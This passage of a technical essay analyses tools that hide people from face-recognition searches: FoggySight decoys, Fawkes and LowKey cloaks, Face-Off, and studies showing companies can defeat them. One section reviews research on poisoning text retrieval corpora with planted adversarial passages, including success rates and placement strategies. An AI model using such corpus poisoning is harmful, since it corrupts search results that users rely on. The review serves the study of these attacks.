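The first claim doesn't include a level of protection. It may refer to the experiment with k = 50, in which recall falls quickly, but the discussion gives a bound of 0.04 for the claim, and that experiment used 0.06. The second claim is about the top result, where decoys at the mean perform worst. Five is the safer figure for planning, but even then the first face on the list may be the correct match almost half the time.

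Five decoys per clean photo could take years to upload. In the experiment, each photo yielded 18 decoys, but few people will post the same picture 18 times. If each new photo can be a decoy for only one person, members of a closed group must upload, on average, as many decoys as they receive. When every member has 50 clean photos in the lookup set, five decoys for each photo means 250 new photos per member. Someone who posts two photos a week would need almost two and a half years.

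### Networks the protectors can't inspect

In all the experiments so far, the protectors could compute gradients on the company's own network. To test what happens without this access, Evtimov and colleagues used a second network with the same architecture, trained on a different photo collection called CASIA-WebFace. They made decoys on one network and ran the search on the other. The random noise they added to help the decoys transfer had a standard deviation of 0.5, about eight times the recommended bound of 0.06. They also took 2,000 smaller steps instead of at most 400.

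Recall at k = 1 fell from 0.9 without protection to below 0.4 with enough decoys. The decoys still worked better on the network they were made on. Both networks had the same architecture, so this was a fairly easy test of whether decoys transfer between networks.

In a harder test, the researchers made decoys on both networks at once and submitted them to Microsoft's Azure Face service. With a bound of 0.5 and 36 decoys for each clean photo, the service identified the protected person in fewer than 10% of searches. This is the most impressive result in the paper because the researchers couldn't see the service's internals.

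It required larger pixel changes and many decoys. At the same standard deviation of 50 levels, a bound of 0.5 lets each pixel change by 25 levels instead of 3. Evtimov and colleagues describe the loss of quality in their sample images as negligible even at this bound, but they didn't ask users whether they would post such photos. In the closed group above, with 36 decoys for each of 50 clean photos, each member would have to upload 1,800 decoys, which would take more than 17 years at two a week.

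It is also unclear how the decoys achieved this. Azure's customers load photos of each person into a group and train the service on it, but Microsoft didn't document what the training does. If the service did more than look up the nearest neighbour, the decoys could have worked by distorting what it learned about each person. The service also sometimes returned no name, which Evtimov and colleagues counted as a success. That is fair from the protected person's point of view, but it doesn't show that a decoy outranked her. The experiment is more than five years old, and Microsoft may have replaced the network since.

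Every decoy in these tests aimed at the mean, so the tests can't show whether a different target vector would have worked better. The scores cover only the top result, and on that measure random photos had done better than the mean in the main experiments. Aiming at random photos might therefore have required fewer than 36 decoys on Azure. But the position of a single photo may transfer less well between networks than the centre of a person's photos, in which case the mean would have been the right choice.

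### Decoys aimed at decoys, and other limits

In the second-round test, protection held up even though the protectors aimed every decoy at an earlier decoy, but they chose those targets at random. Mistaking decoys for genuine photos would probably weaken protection more if they aimed at the mean. Suppose half of the friend's profile now consists of decoys for other people, and her protectors can't tell which half. If they pick photos at random, half of their decoys still aim at genuine photos of her. If they average the whole profile, the result lies halfway between her own mean and the average position of everyone her decoys protect, which may not be close to anybody. Evtimov and colleagues didn't test such a mixture, since all their targets were decoys.

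With only 19 people and five queries per person, each measurement rests on 95 searches, so a recall of 20% at k = 1 means that 19 searches returned a correct match first. Even if the searches were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 29%. The uncertainty is larger than that because photos of the same person aren't independent. A 20-point difference between two rules is unlikely to be chance, but a 10-point difference could be. The comparison is somewhat stronger than this suggests because random photos did better at one setting after another, though all the settings used the same faces.

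Evtimov and colleagues mention running some experiments on the full data set and finding no substantial difference, but they give no figures. A lookup set of billions of photos could give different results because it would contain strangers who happen to look like the friend. Their photos would push some of hers down the list even without decoys. The dependence on one architecture is harder to judge. If another network places a person's photos in several separate groups instead of one, the mean could fall into the empty space between them.

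### One centre or several: evidence from text search

The mean and the random photos can be seen as the two ends of a scale. Protectors could sort the friend's photos into B groups of similar embeddings and aim at the mean of each group. With B = 1 this is the mean rule. With B = 50 every photo is its own group, which amounts to aiming at individual photos. A standard method for forming the groups is k-means. It starts with B provisional centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. (The k in its name is the number of groups and has nothing to do with the number of results.)

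Evtimov and colleagues tested only the two ends of this scale. Researchers who attack text search have tried many points in between. Many search engines now embed every passage in a collection and return the passages whose embeddings are most similar to that of the user's query. An attacker plants a passage whose embedding is close to those of the queries she expects. This also poisons a lookup set, but she wants to get something onto the list of results, whereas FoggySight's protectors want to push something off it.

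In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023), Zhong, Huang and colleagues grouped training queries with k-means and wrote one passage for each group. They counted how often at least one planted passage appeared in the top 20 results for new queries. The table gives the success rates for five text-embedding networks on Natural Questions, a general question-answering data set with 2.6 million passages.

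| Network | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| DPR, one data set | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |
| DPR, several data sets | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |

On four of the five networks, a single passage at the overall mean almost never appeared. With 500 passages, the success rate was at least 50% on every network.

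Contriever is the exception, and the reason is unlikely to apply to faces. All five networks rank passages by the dot product u·v, which doesn't divide by the length of the vectors. Making a passage's vector ten times longer multiplies its positive scores by ten, so one very long vector can outrank ordinary passages for many unrelated queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) found in *GASLITEing the Retrieval* that their planted passages had unusually long vectors on networks of this kind, and that passages with longer vectors tended to be more successful. FoggySight's distance D ignores length, so a decoy can't gain an advantage from a longer vector.

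For a passage vector p of fixed length and queries with mean q̄, the average dot product is q̄·p, which is largest when p points in the same direction as q̄. The mean is the best position for a single passage only in this respect, and a passage with the best average similarity can still never be retrieved. Suppose half of the queries lie at 0 degrees on a circle and half at 90, and each half has genuine passages 30 degrees away from it. A passage planted at the mean, 45 degrees, ranks below the genuine passages on every query. The attacker would do better to place it at 0 degrees and give up the queries at 90. With a second passage at 90 degrees, she could outrank the genuine passages on every query.

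Ben-Tov and Sharif measured how much this depends on the spread of the queries by attacking nine networks on a collection of 8.8 million passages. When the queries all concerned a single subject, such as Harry Potter, ten planted passages reached the top ten results for more than half of new queries, on average, on six of the nine networks. When the queries covered every sort of subject, one passage had no effect, and even 100 passages reached the top ten for only 5 to 20% of queries on most networks. They also observed that networks whose embeddings crowd into one part of the space were easier to attack, and suggest that widely spread queries need more passages to cover them. With only nine networks, other differences between them could explain this correlation.

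Photos of one person probably resemble the single-subject queries more than the mixed ones, which may be why the mean worked as well as it did in FoggySight. Photos that span twenty years, or that show the person wearing glasses in half of them, could be closer to the mixed queries.

In a simulation, Ben-Tov and Sharif skipped writing passages and put vectors exactly at the centres of the query groups. Their actual passages achieved most of the success of these ideal vectors, so the attack's failures came mostly from the number and position of the centres rather than from passages that missed them. Evtimov and colleagues could have run the same check by placing vectors exactly at the mean or at the clean photos. This would have shown how much of the difference between their rules was due to the target vectors and how much to decoys that missed them.

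The second result concerns the choice between an average and an actual example. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared several ways of choosing centres, all with ideal vectors. One was k-medoids, a relative of k-means in which each centre has to be one of the actual queries. Overall, k-means did best. On some networks, with fewer than about 100 passages, a greedy method was slightly ahead, by around half a percentage point in one case. It repeatedly picks the query whose position would reach the top ten for the most other queries. That method needs to know what else is in the collection, which an attacker on text search often doesn't. Face protectors know the friend's public photos, so they could estimate which clean photos a decoy has to beat. (Ben-Tov and Sharif also argue that finding the best set of centres is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method for it is known. The claim is plausible, but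 their proof requires vectors of length 1 and then uses longer ones.)

Three differences limit how much of this carries over to faces. The first is that text attackers usually have a large sample of queries. According to *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025), Zhong and colleagues assume access to a complete training set of them. Face protectors have no queries and must use the friend's posted photos instead.

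Transfer is also much weaker in the text experiments. When Zhong and colleagues computed passages on one network and tested them on a similar one, the success rate was below 0.5%, and no passages succeeded across different families of networks. This doesn't contradict the Azure result, because Evtimov and colleagues computed their photos for Azure on several networks at once, which Zhong and colleagues didn't do with their passages.

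The most important difference is that a text attacker succeeds by getting one planted passage onto the list, while the friend needs her own photos to disappear from it. One of Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests shows that planted passages can reach the list without displacing much of what was already there. They invented a phone brand and planted ten passages advertising it in a collection full of text about real phones. The invented brand went from never appearing in the top ten to appearing for 76.2% of new phone queries. Over the same queries, the iPhone's rate fell only from 77.5% to 75.0%, and the Galaxy's stayed at 82.5%. One planted passage for each group of queries takes up only one of the ten places on the list.

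Protectors therefore need about k decoys at each centre to fill a list of k results from the nearest one, so N decoys can cover about N/k centres. With 200 decoys and a searcher who reads ten results, the friend's protectors could cover 20 centres, each standing for two or three of her 50 clean photos. If the searcher reads 50 results, they could cover only four. These estimates are rough because they ignore misses and any clean photos that lie between a centre and the query.

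## Fawkes: moving one's own photos toward another person

FoggySight's protectors move their photos toward the friend they want to hide. A person using a Fawkes cloak, say Alice, instead alters photos of herself so that their embeddings leave the region where her face belongs and end up near a stranger's. Evtimov and colleagues found in their solo test that altering one's own photos fails against face lookup if a quarter of them are left unaltered. But *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) addresses a different opponent, a tracker who scrapes labelled photos and trains a classifier on them.

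### What the classifier learns about Alice

A tracker can take an existing embedding network, add a last layer with one output for each person, and train only that layer. If every photo of Alice in the training set is cloaked, the layer learns to assign the label "Alice" to the region where the cloaked photos' embeddings lie. The tracker notices nothing wrong, because the classifier recognises her in all of these photos. When a street camera later takes an uncloaked picture of her, its embedding lies in her original region. No training photo there is labelled "Alice", so the classifier identifies her as someone else whose embeddings are nearby.

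Suppose, to simplify, that embeddings lie on a line and the classifier gives each photo to the person whose average training photo is nearest. Alice's clean photos are at 0 and Bob's are at 4. Alice chooses Tina, a stranger at 10, as her target identity, and her cloaked photos get as far as 9. A clean photo of Alice is then 4 away from Bob and 9 away from what the classifier has learnt as Alice, so it goes to Bob. In general, the cloak works when

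‖f(x) − b‖ < ‖f(x) − c‖

where x is a clean photo of Alice, c is the average embedding of her cloaked photos, and b is the average embedding of the closest other person in the tracker's data.

This condition doesn't involve Tina, so she need not be in the tracker's data. Shan and colleagues excluded the target identity from that data in their experiments. If Tina is in the data, Alice is no worse off, but Tina may be, because the classifier could mistake photos of her for Alice.

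The condition also shows why a tracker with few identities is harder to fool. If the tracker follows only Alice and Carl, who is at 12, a clean photo of Alice is closer to her own cloaked photos than to Carl, and the classifier still identifies her correctly. Adding people to the data makes it more likely that one of them is close to the real Alice. Shan and colleagues built small classifiers from PubFig, which has photos of 65 public figures. The cloaks prevented recognition 68% of the time when the classifier covered two people, and more than 99% of the time when it covered more than six. Random guessing between two people would already miss Alice half the time, so 68% is weak protection. A stalker who wants to tell three neighbours apart may therefore be harder to fool than a company tracking a million people.

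### Two ways to compute a cloak

The most direct way to get away from one's own embedding is to maximise the distance from it:

maximise ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖, subject to DSSIM(x, x + δ) ≤ ε

DSSIM, short for structural dissimilarity, is a measure of how different two images look to a person. Shan and colleagues use it in place of a limit on each pixel and set the perturbation bound ε at 0.007. They call this problem the ideal, but Fawkes solves another one. It takes a photo t of the target identity and moves Alice's photo toward that:

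minimise ‖f(x + δ) − f(t)‖, subject to DSSIM(x, x + δ) ≤ ε

Shan and colleagues describe t as a landmark that makes the search fast and efficient in a very complex space. Part of the benefit is that the distance to t has a nonzero gradient from the first step, and the destination stays the same throughout. The direct method, like FoggySight's solo test, starts from a zero gradient and needs a random push, which influences where it ends up.

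The landmark also keeps the software from moving an embedding too far. Maximising a distance has no natural stopping point, so the software may produce a vector unlike that of any real face. If most embeddings had a length of about 10 and those of Alice's photos had a length of 30, a tracker could find and discard them with a simple outlier check. The distance to the landmark is smallest at the embedding of an actual photo, which by itself looks normal.

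For each of Alice's photos, Fawkes picks a new t at random from the photos of the target identity. This makes the pixel changes differ from photo to photo, so a tracker can't easily find a common pattern and subtract it.

### The rule for choosing the target identity

Fawkes draws K people at random from a public collection of labelled faces. For each candidate k it averages the embeddings of that person's photos to get a centre C_k, and then it chooses

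T = argmax over k of ( min over Alice's photos x of ‖f(x) − C_k‖ )

For each candidate, the software measures the distance from the candidate's centre to Alice's closest photo, then picks the candidate for whom this distance is largest. Suppose Alice has three photos, at distances of 12, 11 and 3 from Carl's centre and 8, 7 and 6 from Dana's. Carl is farther away on average, but the software picks Dana. Aiming at Carl would move the third photo only about 3 units, leaving a nearly clean photo of Alice in the training set.

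(The rule measures distances to centres, whereas the cloaks aim at individual photos. A photo of Dana that is unusual for her could still be rather close to Alice.)

Shan and colleagues want the target to be dissimilar to Alice because the classifier has to learn features from the cloaked photos that the real Alice doesn't have. In their illustration, the target identity for Gwyneth Paltrow is a male actor, Patrick Dempsey. The condition above requires c to be farther from Alice's clean photos than the nearest other person is, and a cloak that reaches its target vector can't move a photo farther than the distance to the target identity.

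But a fixed perturbation bound also limits the movement. Suppose it lets a photo's embedding move up to 6 units in any direction. If the target identity is 4 units away, the embedding moves only 4 units. If the target is 10 or 20 units away, it moves 6 units in either case. Choosing a target more than 6 units away therefore doesn't increase the movement. It can even reduce it, because real networks don't allow equal movement in every direction. Making a woman's photo resemble a bearded man's may require more noticeable changes, so under the same bound its embedding would move less than it would toward someone more like her.

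Two of the experiments suggest that the target doesn't have to be the most dissimilar candidate. In one, Shan and colleagues chose a target identity at an average distance from Alice instead of the largest, and protection was still 100%. They report that the two choices did equally well on their own classifiers and on Face++, a commercial service, and that both work consistently if the tracker knows more than about 30 people. With that many people, somebody is probably close enough to Alice for a moderate shift to be enough. In the other, the software stopped each cloak once it had covered 80% of the distance to its target vector, and protection was again 100%. A cloak therefore doesn't have to reach its target vector, whereas a FoggySight decoy must be closer to the query than the friend's clean photos are. Both changes were meant to make cloaks harder to detect, because a tracker might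 notice that Alice's photos are suspiciously close to somebody else's, or that they form two widely separated groups.

### What the 2020 tests found

Shan and colleagues trained four embedding networks, using two architectures and two photo collections, and let Alice and the tracker each use one. The tracker then trained a final layer on PubFig or on FaceScrub, another collection of photos of public figures. They measured protection as the share of Alice's clean photos that the classifier labeled as someone else.

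When Alice and the tracker used the same network, protection was 100%. When they used different ones, the cloaks moved her embeddings only slightly on the tracker's network. Shan and colleagues therefore used adversarial training, in which they trained Alice's network further on altered images until small alterations affected it less. A cloak that moves an embedding on such a network has to change features that other networks probably also use. With cloaks made on this network, protection was between 95% and 100% for every combination of networks. It was 100% when the tracker trained a network from scratch on photos of more than 10,000 people. The paper's headline figure of 95% or more therefore depends on adversarial training whenever Alice doesn't have the tracker's network.

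Tests on commercial services show the same dependence. Shan and colleagues uploaded 50 cloaked photos of one co-author to each service, then queried it with 32 clean ones.

| Service | Ordinary cloaks | Robust cloaks |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Face | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 34% | 100% |
| Face++ | 0% | 100% |

Amazon's service computes how similar the query is to each labelled photo and reports a match above a threshold, without training a classifier on the uploaded photos. Shan and colleagues hadn't designed Fawkes for such a system, but they expected it to work anyway because cloaked and clean photos are far apart in embedding space.

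The three perfect scores come from tests with one person and 32 queries. Even for that person, 32 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 9%. The services may also have had few other faces to choose from. A person can be hard to match above a threshold and still be the closest match in a large collection.

### A second account aimed at the real Alice

If the tracker has clean photos of Alice as well as cloaked ones, perhaps from a newspaper or a friend's profile, the classifier can learn to label both the clean and cloaked regions "Alice". In the test with FaceScrub, protection dropped below 39% when more than 15% of a person's training photos were clean.

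Shan and colleagues suggest that Alice open a second account under another name, known in computer security as a "Sybil" account. She fills it with photos of a different face, which may come from public sources, a friend or an image generator. The software alters these photos so that their embeddings move toward those of Alice's clean photos. They are decoys in the same sense as FoggySight's. The second account thus puts another name in the region where Alice's face belongs, from which her cloaks have removed her own name.

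Alice takes the target vectors from her own photos because she doesn't know which clean photos have leaked. For each cloaked photo she posts, the second account gets one decoy aimed at the uncloaked original. This resembles FoggySight's rule of aiming at individual photos. The method works only if the leaked photos and future queries look roughly like the ones she chose to post.

With one decoy per cloaked photo, protection stayed above 87% as long as fewer than 31% of Alice's photos were clean. Two decoys per photo added about 5.5 percentage points. In their introduction, Shan and colleagues claim protection above 80% when half of the training photos are clean. These figures all assume that Alice knows the tracker's network. When the software computed the decoys on four candidate networks at once and the tracker used one of them, protection still averaged above 65% with up to 31% of her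 photos clean.

These ratios are low for a face lookup. If half of Alice's 100 photos are clean, she has 50 cloaked photos and therefore 50 decoys, one for each clean photo. With perfectly placed decoys at that ratio, a lookup would still rank Alice first in about half of all searches. Decoys probably work better against a classifier because its last layer has only one set of weights for each person. Alice's weights have to fit both her clean photos and her cloaked ones, which are far away, whereas the second account's weights only have to fit the region around her real face. The second account therefore tends to get the higher score on a new clean photo of Alice.

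If the second account shows a friend's face, the friend could be mistaken for Alice, which is the same risk a FoggySight protector runs by supplying all the decoys. Using a generated face instead avoids this risk.

### LowKey: moving away without a target identity

Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, object that high-performance face recognition doesn't train a classifier on each person's photos at all. It embeds them with a fixed network and looks up the nearest neighbours. Their tool therefore drops the target identity and simply pushes each photo away from its own embedding. Leaving out scaling factors and the step that crops and aligns the face, it solves

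maximise the average over i of [ ‖fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)‖² + ‖fᵢ(G(x′)) − fᵢ(x)‖² ] − α · LPIPS(x, x′)

Here x′ is the altered photo, the fᵢ are four face recognition networks, and G blurs the image slightly. LPIPS, another measure of visible difference, compares the internal vectors that an image classifier produces for the two pictures. It acts as a penalty rather than a fixed limit, so some photos change more than others.

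The blurred term makes the alteration smoother, so the cloak still works if the company blurs photos before embedding them. It should also solve the zero-gradient problem. At the start x′ equals x, but the blurred copy already has a slightly different embedding, so there is a direction to move in.

The test was much larger than the one in the Fawkes paper. Cherepanova and colleagues chose 100 of the 530 people in FaceScrub and altered all of those people's photos in the lookup set. For the test on Amazon's service, they added a million photos of strangers. They ran Fawkes on the same faces, using its published code at the highest setting. The table gives the share of queries that returned the right person among the results, which FoggySight calls discovery.

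| Search | Clean photos | Fawkes | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 1 result | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, 50 results | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Azure, 1 result | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

The Fawkes column is hard to reconcile with 100% protection. The threshold may have mattered, because the service in the earlier test could return no name when its confidence was low, while Cherepanova and colleagues looked for the closest match. They also point out that the lookup set in the earlier test contained only 50 images. But the row for 50 results suggests that the Fawkes cloaks didn't move the photos very far on Amazon's network. For almost every query, at least one cloaked photo of the right person was still among the 50 closest in a collection with a million strangers.

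Using several networks accounts for much of LowKey's success. When Cherepanova and colleagues computed cloaks on a single network and tested them on a different one, a search that returned 50 results found the right person in up to 53% of cases. When they computed cloaks on all four networks, the rate was at most 5.5%, and it was between 2.4% and 4.2% on four smaller networks that had not been used to compute the cloaks. The smaller networks were closely related to the first four and trained on the same photos, so the results on commercial services are better evidence that the cloaks transfer.

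The results were worse for large photos, because the services' own cropping and resizing affects them more. In a test with ten people, Amazon's search for 50 results found the right person for 32.5% of queries, even at the strongest setting. With only five photos of each person in the lookup set instead of about 17, this fell to 11%. Both results are consistent with each cloaked photo having an independent 2.3% chance of making the list, which predicts 32.5% for 17 photos and 10.9% for five. The fit may be partly luck, since there were only 200 queries, but it shows how a lookup differs from a classifier. Each additional cloaked photo gives a lookup another chance to find Alice, whereas it reinforces a classifier's error about where her face belongs in embedding space. Cherepanova and colleagues therefore advise people to post new profile pictures less often, while Shan and colleagues suggest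 flooding the tracker with more cloaked ones.

LowKey visibly adds spots to the skin and alters its texture, while Fawkes at its highest setting can draw lines on the nose or something like a moustache. When Cherepanova and colleagues increased the penalty α from 0.05 to 0.08 to make LowKey's changes smaller, Amazon found the right person among 50 results for 17.2% of queries instead of 2.4%. They wonder whether anyone can fool a modern system without visible changes. All these results come from the networks available at the time, and *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) shows that a company can defeat both tools by waiting for better networks.

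### Face-Off: a similar target identity for a new photo

*Face-Off* (Chandrasekaran, Gao and colleagues, 2021) addresses a different situation, in which a social media platform already has clean, tagged photos of Alice and tries to recognise her in each new photo she uploads. The new photo is the query, so altering it is evasion, not poisoning. This can stop the platform from tagging her automatically, but it doesn't prevent her from being recognised in street camera footage.

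Face-Off can work with or without a target identity. Let S(y) be the average distance from the altered photo to all the photos of person y. Without a target, the software maximises S for Alice. With one, it looks for a small change that makes S lower for the target than for anybody else by a margin κ. (The printed formula compares the target with the farthest other person rather than the nearest, which looks like a mistake.) Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that pushing a photo away from all of Alice's photos worked better than pushing it away from their mean. The software can also multiply the pixel change by a factor α, which makes the change more visible but helps it transfer.

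Face-Off looks for the smallest change that puts the photo closer to another person than to Alice, so a target identity that already resembles her has an advantage. Fawkes allows a fixed amount of change and looks for the largest shift. In a user study, Face-Off's website accordingly picked a target identity whose embedding was similar to that of the uploaded face. Chandrasekaran and colleagues had the impression from their experiments that people of the same gender or race tend to be closer together in embedding space, and that this seems to matter for choosing a target identity. To find the best one, they tried every candidate. They also noticed that for some people, including members of minorities, even large changes didn't transfer to the commercial services.

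Their tests on those services say less about target choice than one would hope. The main one used a single pair, with Matt Damon's photos moving toward Leonardo DiCaprio's. The services began to reject the match with the real Damon when the pixel change had a length of about 4.5 for Amazon, 6 for Azure and 12 for Face++. The test took place in August 2018, and the same images still worked in August 2020. Another test covered all 30 ordered pairs of six celebrities and counted how often the right person was among the top three results:

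| Factor α (margin κ = 0) | Face++ | Azure | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 96% | 78% | 95% |
| 5.0 | 54% | 16% | 55% |
| 8.2 | 22% | 6% | 35% |

These are averages over the 30 pairs, with no separate figures for similar and dissimilar ones. It would have been useful to know whether moving Barack Obama's photos toward Morgan Freeman's took a smaller change than moving them toward Taylor Swift's. The strongest protection also required more alteration than users had judged. In a study of a portrait with factors between 1.4 and 2.4, only 40% of the participants had no problem with uploading at least one of the altered versions. (The study used a different stand-in network, so the factors aren't exactly comparable.)

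### Is the target identity worth having?

Moving all of a person's photos toward the same target identity can protect her better against a classifier than moving each in a different direction, though neither Shan nor Cherepanova and their colleagues discuss this. Suppose Alice has four photos with nearly the same embedding, and each cloak moves one of them 9 units. If all four move toward Tina, their average also moves 9 units. If they move in different directions that cancel out, the average stays where it was, and a classifier that compares photos with averages will still recognise her. In a lookup, the directions make no difference, because every cloaked photo is still 9 units from the query. LowKey's 0.1% on Azure, which trains on the uploaded photos, suggests either that its cloaks don't cancel out in practice or that Azure's training doesn't depend on averages.

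LowKey's better results don't show that pushing away is the better choice of direction, because LowKey also used four networks built for faces, included the cropping step in its calculations, and made visible changes. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried both kinds of alteration on their own networks, but their two success rates can't be compared because the test was stricter for photos with a target identity. The network had to recognise those photos as the target, while a photo without a target counted as a success if the network recognised anybody other than the true person. Settling the question would require computing both kinds of cloak on the same networks, with the same limit on visible change, and testing them against a lookup and a classifier separately.

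## When the face recognition company adapts

A face search company keeps the photos it scrapes and can process them again whenever it gets a better network. In 2020 Shan and colleagues claimed at least 95% protection "regardless of how the tracker trains its model". Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested that claim a year later and concluded that no tool of this kind can keep a face private.

### Who moves last

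Radiya-Dixit and colleagues base their argument on a security game, which specifies the order in which the user and the company act. In the usual version, the user alters her photos, the company trains on them once, and somebody submits an unaltered photo of her. She wins if the company's network misidentifies her and the alterations are hard to see. They extend the game to many rounds. In each round, the user posts new photos, and the company adds them to everything it scraped before and then chooses how to train. Both sides may change their methods between rounds, but the user can't change a photo that the company already has.

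A photo from the first round therefore has to fool every network the company will ever use, for as long as the face stays recognisable. A network trained on photos of someone at 20 can still recognise the same person at 30. If each year brought an independent 20% chance of a network that defeats the alteration, the photo would have about an 11% chance of staying protected for ten years. Once one network succeeds, the company can compare queries with the old photos and ignore anything the user uploads later, even if it was altered with a better tool. This is why Radiya-Dixit and colleagues deny that there is an arms race.

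The user has the advantage in evasion, where she alters the query, because the company has to commit to a network first and she can then adapt to it. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) takes this approach with patterns to paint on the face.

### The company that waits

An "oblivious" company knows nothing about cloaks and switches to better networks as they appear. To simulate one, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used the celebrity photos in FaceScrub. They picked one person at a time, altered all of that person's lookup photos at the tool's strongest setting, and searched for the nearest neighbour of each clean test photo. They repeated this for 20 people and averaged the error rates.

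The original Fawkes, version 0.3, substantially raised the error rate only on the network it used to compute its cloaks. Version 1.0 computed its cloaks with a new network and caused a 100% error rate on it. This version also worked on several older networks but failed on MagFace, a face recognition network from March 2021. LowKey worked on MagFace but failed on a version of CLIP, a general image network from OpenAI, that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had trained further on faces. That network's error rate was 16% for people protected by LowKey and about 8% for unprotected people.

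These results support the argument less directly than they seem to. MagFace came out a month before Fawkes 1.0, so the cloak failed on a network that already existed. The CLIP result also required a deliberate step beyond waiting. Ordinary further training on faces raised CLIP's accuracy above 95% but removed most of its resistance to cloaks. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues restored the resistance by averaging the weights of the networks before and after this training, which lowered the accuracy to 92%. A company that didn't know about cloaks and cared only about accuracy would have kept the vulnerable version.

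Their experiment with ordinary object photos gives better evidence on the effect of time. They altered images to fool four networks from 2015, so that the correct label was never among those networks' top five answers. They then tested later networks on the same images. One from December 2015 ranked the correct label first for 8% of the altered images, and one from October 2020 did so for 57%, compared with 83% for clean images. Newer networks weren't always better, since one from 2018 scored 49% and one from 2019 only 29%. But the best available network kept improving, and a company can choose that one.

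### The company that trains on cloaks

An "adaptive" company immediately starts training a network to resist the cloaks. Fawkes is free to download and LowKey has a website, so the company can run both on faces it already has. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did this with 265 of the FaceScrub celebrities. They trained a network to output the same name for a person's clean and altered photos, which it could do well only by relying on features that the cloaks leave intact. They then discarded the layer that outputs names and used the rest to compute embeddings for people who weren't among the 265.

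Before this training, the tools caused errors on 55 to 77% of protected people's test photos, compared with 8% for unprotected people. Afterwards, protected people were no harder to recognise than anyone else. The result also held for classifiers and on PubFig, which the researchers hadn't used in training. Classifiers with a newly trained last layer had been the easiest systems to fool, with error rates of at least 93%, but the same kind of training brought their error rates back to normal.

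The Fawkes team had expected this to fail. In 2020, Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, suggested that his company could use Fawkes to improve its network. Ben Zhao, one of the tool's creators, replied in a UChicago CS article that training on cloaked images would corrupt the network, because the company wouldn't know which photos were cloaked. That is true of the photos it scrapes, but it would know which photos it had cloaked itself, and training on those turned out to be enough to overcome the cloaks.

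A tool could in principle give each user a secret alteration, so that learning to ignore one person's cloaks wouldn't help with another's. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call this an open problem and add that a company could still wait for a better network.

### Finding the altered photos

The company can also train a detector for altered photos. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a small image classifier on clean and altered photos of 25 people and tested it on photos of 20 others.

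| Detector trained on | Tested on | Altered photos it found |
|---|---|---|
| Fawkes | Fawkes, strongest setting | 99.8% |
| Fawkes | Fawkes, weakest setting | 98.4% |
| LowKey | LowKey | 99.8% |
| Fawkes | LowKey | 99.8% |
| LowKey | Fawkes, strongest setting | 43.9% |

Half of the test photos were altered, which makes the detector look more precise than it would be where altered photos are rare. Its precision on Fawkes implies that it wrongly flagged about 0.2% of clean photos. If only one photo in 10,000 on the web is cloaked, then in a million photos the detector would flag nearly all of the 100 cloaked ones, along with about 2,000 clean ones. About 95% of the flagged photos would therefore be clean. That hardly matters to a company that only wants to discard suspicious photos, but it matters a great deal if police take an interest in people who use such tools, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues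 fear.

If the company discards cloaked photos, someone who has no clean ones isn't exposed, because she drops out of the lookup set. But the friend in FoggySight has clean photos in the set, and once the decoys are gone, a search can find only those. Evtimov and colleagues didn't study detection, and wrote that the scheme works as long as the ratio of decoys to clean photos holds. With 50 clean photos and 250 decoys, a detector that finds 98.4% of the decoys would leave four. To have 250 left, her protectors would need to upload more than 15,000, or almost 450 against the weakest detector in the table.

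The company can also use a cruder filter that needs no detector, keeping only photos from before 2020, when the first of these tools came out. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that even a perfect tool would have come too late for people who already had photos online by then. The filter wouldn't work for people who joined social media later, or for children whose faces have changed since.

### Does a robust network recognise fewer people?

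In 2020, Evtimov and colleagues gave a reason why companies wouldn't do any of this. Research had found that networks trained to resist altered images often do worse on ordinary ones. A company that earns its money from ordinary searches would be reluctant to make those searches worse to identify a few people who use cloaks.

Some robust networks are less accurate on clean photos. The CLIP version that resisted LowKey, for example, was less accurate than MagFace, which identified 96.6% of clean test photos. But a company can run both kinds of network. In one design, MagFace searches first, and the robust network searches only if MagFace finds no close match. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues set the threshold so that fewer than 2% of clean photos needed the second search. The combined system was at least as accurate as MagFace on clean photos and also recognised most of the protected people. In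 the other design, both networks search every time, and an investigator sees each network's top result. The correct name was among these two results more often than among MagFace's top two, because the networks make different mistakes.

The older research also addressed a harder problem: training networks to resist an opponent who can compute a new alteration against the finished network. A face search company has to resist only alterations that people have already made. The accuracy argument therefore doesn't protect FoggySight, although running two networks does cost the company more.

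### What remains of the target

Let h be the company's new network, and suppose it gives the altered photo almost the same embedding as the original, so that h(x + δ) ≈ h(x). Then for any query q

D(h(q), h(x + δ)) ≈ D(h(q), h(x))

This expression does not contain v, the target vector toward which the software moved the photo on the old network. Alice could have aimed at a man, a woman who looks like her or no one, and her photo would still end up among her other photos. The adaptive test supports this for two kinds of choice, since it covered Fawkes, which moves photos toward another person, and LowKey, which only moves them away from their original position.

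Radiya-Dixit and colleagues discuss decoys as a way to beat the two-network system, but didn't test them. A cloaked photo often lies far from every real face, so MagFace finds no close match for a clean query and the robust network takes over. A decoy near the friend's face would give MagFace a confident but wrong match. The company could respond by running the detector on whatever photo MagFace returns and using the robust network if that photo looks altered. This response is also untested, but each part of it worked on cloaks.

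If h cancelled the alteration completely, a decoy would work as an ordinary photo of the protector. It would no longer hide the friend, and the protector would have added a usable photo of herself to the lookup set.

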